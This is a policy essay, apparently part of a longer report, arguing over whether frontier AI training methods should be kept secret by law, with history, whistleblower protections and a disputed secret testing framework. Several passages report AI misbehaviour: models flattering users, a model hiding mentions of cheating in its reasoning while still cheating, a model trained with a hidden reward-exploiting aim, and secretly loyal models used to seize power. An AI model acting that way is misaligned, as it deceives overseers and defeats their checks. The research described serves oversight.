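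The Corson panel, which had heard from the intelligence agencies, accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication. It mainly argued that a country stays ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals can use them, which it called "security by accomplishment". In terms of the model, the panel cared more about keeping *s* low than about making *d* long.

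The panel did not reject every restriction. It thought the government should leave university research alone unless four conditions all held. A method that cuts the cost of a training run to a third would meet some of them:

| Corson panel's condition | Does the method meet it? |
|---|---|
| The field is moving fast, and results soon reach applications | Yes |
| The technology has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | Probably, since a training recipe is a production technique |
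| The rival would gain a significant military benefit in the near term | Disputed |
| The United States is the only source, or other sources protect the information equally well | Only until a foreign laboratory finds or publishes it |

The panel's own tests might therefore justify restricting a few unpublished methods. But a law covering "all data" about frontier training would fail those tests, because it would also restrict thousands of results that foreigners already have or could not put to military use.

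President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, fundamental research, defined much as in the export rules, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work, the government should classify it. Officials may not rely on vaguer pressure or improvised contract terms. In November 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that the directive still applied.

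NSDD-189 protects universities more than AI companies, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Officials wrote it when most of the science that worried them happened in universities, which wanted to publish. It could not stop officials from restricting a training method that a company does not plan to publish. But a born-secret law would also cover the university researchers the directive was meant to protect.

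### What companies have already stopped publishing

Scientists have already lost access to some AI research because companies keep it secret for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months. A Stanford-led team that scores leading developers on disclosure gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although it had changed some of its questions.

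State secrecy would therefore harm science less than it would have in 2017, when Google published the transformer. The harm would still be considerable, because commercial secrecy is incomplete and temporary. Companies publish some methods once their advantage has faded, and researchers who move to universities bring an understanding of what works. Classification would block both routes until an official decided otherwise.

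University researchers also contribute methods that companies adopt. FlashAttention, published in 2022 by a team mostly at Stanford, speeds up training by using a chip's memory more efficiently, and it soon became standard across the industry. Direct preference optimisation, the simpler alternative to RLHF, also came from Stanford, in 2023. A law that covered techniques for improving frontier models or training them more cheaply would apply to both. Chinese companies have used them too, so supporters of secrecy can fairly say that American universities help the country's rivals, though American companies probably gained more because they have far more chips.

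Open models would be harder to protect from such a law than academic papers. Developers of open models publish their weights, and some also publish their data and code so that others can check and repeat the work. Because weights can reveal training methods, an agency enforcing secrecy would have to restrict open weights. American students would then learn mainly from foreign models.

### Why safety researchers need to know about training

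Toner is right that test results and risk assessments overlap very little with the training methods that rivals want. Research on how to make a model safe overlaps more, because many safety methods are themselves training methods.

Some training methods are both safety research and valuable trade secrets, so an official could not treat them as only one or the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, used human comparisons to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs goals that were hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same approach to help turn language models into a commercial product. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. It makes the model less harmful and also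 saves money by reducing the need for human labellers.

If companies had kept reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) secret for safety, rivals would have had worse models, but independent researchers could not have studied the method's faults. Those researchers have since found that RLHF can train models to flatter users, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

People who test a finished model also need to know how its developer trained it. Many evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to cheat. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning cheating but often still cheated. Unless a developer discloses whether it used such penalties, an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the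 model does not cheat.

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps inspectors. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known faults in the reward models that score answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data all succeeded within 90 hours. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. This was one experiment with a planted fault, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. It is still good evidence that inspectors who can only query a finished model can miss something serious.

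### Employees who report a danger

Employees are often the first to know about a dangerous training method. In September 2026, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, former engineers and senior staff of large AI companies were warning of possible catastrophe if the companies' models developed without control. Trade secret law already makes it risky for such people to give details, but they have some protection. Federal law lets a person confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects certain safety staff at the largest developers who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

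Classification would narrow the routes for reporting safety concerns. Suppose an engineer thinks a new training method is teaching a model to hide its mistakes from testers. Today she might be able to explain this to California's attorney general under SB 53. If the method were classified, she could not give the details to state officials who lacked clearances. She could still report it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. If she told a journalist, prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act, and she could not argue in her defense that the public needed to know.

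Her employer or a government agency could also end her career more quietly by raising doubts about her clearance. The law forbids officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but she would have to prove the motive, and American courts have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

### Cleared inspectors and exemptions

Supporters of secrecy could reply that inspectors can hold security clearances too. In 1988 Congress created a small independent board to advise on safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants, and its experts can see classified information. Outside scientists with clearances also regularly review American nuclear weapons.

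The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the government's classified tests of AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the test standards and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch an error. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

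Such centres could probably check a classified training method competently, and they would be independent of the developers. But they work mainly for the Defense Department, which might be eager to buy the model, so they would not be independent of the government. A few approved centres would also replace a research community in which a graduate student can try to repeat a company's result and publish a failure to do so.

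Nuclear history supports this worry. In December 1949, officials at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland as part of a military test of methods for detecting Soviet plants. Residents did not learn of it until 1986. The independent safety board was established in 1988, more than four decades after the plant began work.

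Congress could also exempt safety research from a secrecy law. An exemption for test results, accident reports and general descriptions of a danger would be fairly easy to write and would preserve much of the information the public needs. An exemption for safety methods would be much harder to write, because a company could call RLHF a safety method to publish it while an official called it a capability to stop publication.

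Secrecy could also delay outside audits. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord in September, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The accord also commits them to board oversight, and independent board committees will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. If auditors needed Top Secret clearances to see how a model was trained, and clearance investigations took as long as they did in late 2024, many auditors could not start until the end of August 2027.

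### The dispute over a secret testing framework

Only a small group of officials and companies knows the rules of the government's framework for testing frontier models. The framework is a current example of the effects of secrecy in AI policy, but only a partial guide to how officials would handle training methods.

The White House met the order's deadline of 1 August. Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not reveal the framework's contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was unpublished but not classified, while the benchmarks and the thresholds for deciding which models to cover were classified.

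Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against concentrated executive power, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four agencies. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

The first release, 132 pages long, came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, shows page after page of grey redactions. He could learn little more than that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussion.

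Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and the legal authority for the arrangements. On 30 October the government refused all of it, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement in September to produce records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of 30 documents, which run to 60 pages:

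| Withheld records | Pages | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Protection for presidential and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

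Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the August report that the framework was not classified. That report may have been wrong, the text may include some classified thresholds, or someone may have classified it later. Officials may classify a document after a member of the public requests it, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

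Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and a list of thresholds might reveal which hacking techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. Semafor's columnist points out that regulators do not use secret tests for medicines or cars, but he also thinks a government would want to keep knowledge of a model's offensive cyber abilities private. These reasons do not explain why the public cannot see the legal basis for the framework, or why "trusted partner" has no published definition. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department body, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

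*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues on Protect Democracy's behalf that the executive branch is choosing which customers get access to the technology under the voluntary scheme. The list of withheld records gives this some support, because it describes 28 messages, sent between 25 June and 17 September, in which officials named the partners they had cleared. But the government says the names came from the companies' own customer lists, so officials may have been approving choices the companies had already made.

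White House policy has since become a little more open about companies, though not about the framework. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as a one-page set of voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. In October the president also created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

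### Britain's access to American models

Secrecy about American models can also shut out allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, regularly tests advanced models before release, by agreement with the companies. In late September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

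A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted him as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as one of two times within a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The policy was apparently not applied uniformly, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

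There is a reasonable case for a short American head start, since a model that finds software flaws could be used against American networks. But the Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent director and only a few dozen technical staff, according to enikos.gr, and it had a growing number of models to evaluate. An ally's testers would have had to wait for a smaller, busier team to finish.

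The White House reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Telegraph report carried by The Business Times. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. By early December the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, the model solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. The institute had expected to use that test for months. Because British officials had tested the model themselves, Britain's cyber security agency could act on the result, and it urged organisations to disconnect any system that did not need the internet.

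Formal secrecy about training methods would be harder to reverse with a few weeks of lobbying. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, although British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain built its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only after Congress amended the law in 1958. If American law restricted training methods in the same way, British evaluators might still be able to test a finished model, but they would need a special agreement to learn how a company had made it.

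### Concentrated power and armed rivals

Critics of secrecy worry most about who would hold the secrets. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. In August, the judge in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ruled that the government had punished the company unlawfully. If officials could also decide which of a company's discoveries were secret, they would have another way to pressure it, and the company might be forbidden to explain the dispute in public.

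Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, for instance by training models to be secretly loyal to them. Those models could then enter government and the armed forces unnoticed. This is speculative, and nobody has shown it happening. But outsiders would find it much harder to detect under the strictest security levels, which let only a small cleared group examine how a company trained its models. Rules that divide each part of the work among several people and let inspectors read the records would reduce this risk without publishing anything.

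The opposing worry is that openness helps rivals. Anyone, including a Chinese military laboratory, can read a published method, and no later rule can take it back. Even Arnold, a critic of excessive government secrecy, thinks transparency cannot protect AI companies from Chinese spies. He compares them with private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, where disclosure rules alone would plainly be inadequate. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's institute, whose work depended on access to models, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing the models.

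Arnold is also worried about concentrated power, but he thinks the greatest danger is a Chinese monopoly on the most advanced AI, which could give Beijing military and economic superiority over everyone else. Secrecy might be worth some loss of oversight at home if it prevented that monopoly, but not if Chinese companies were going to find the methods anyway. Arnold wants the White House to convene a task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials to decide which models belong in the strictest tier. He does not say who outside the executive branch would check how officials used that power.
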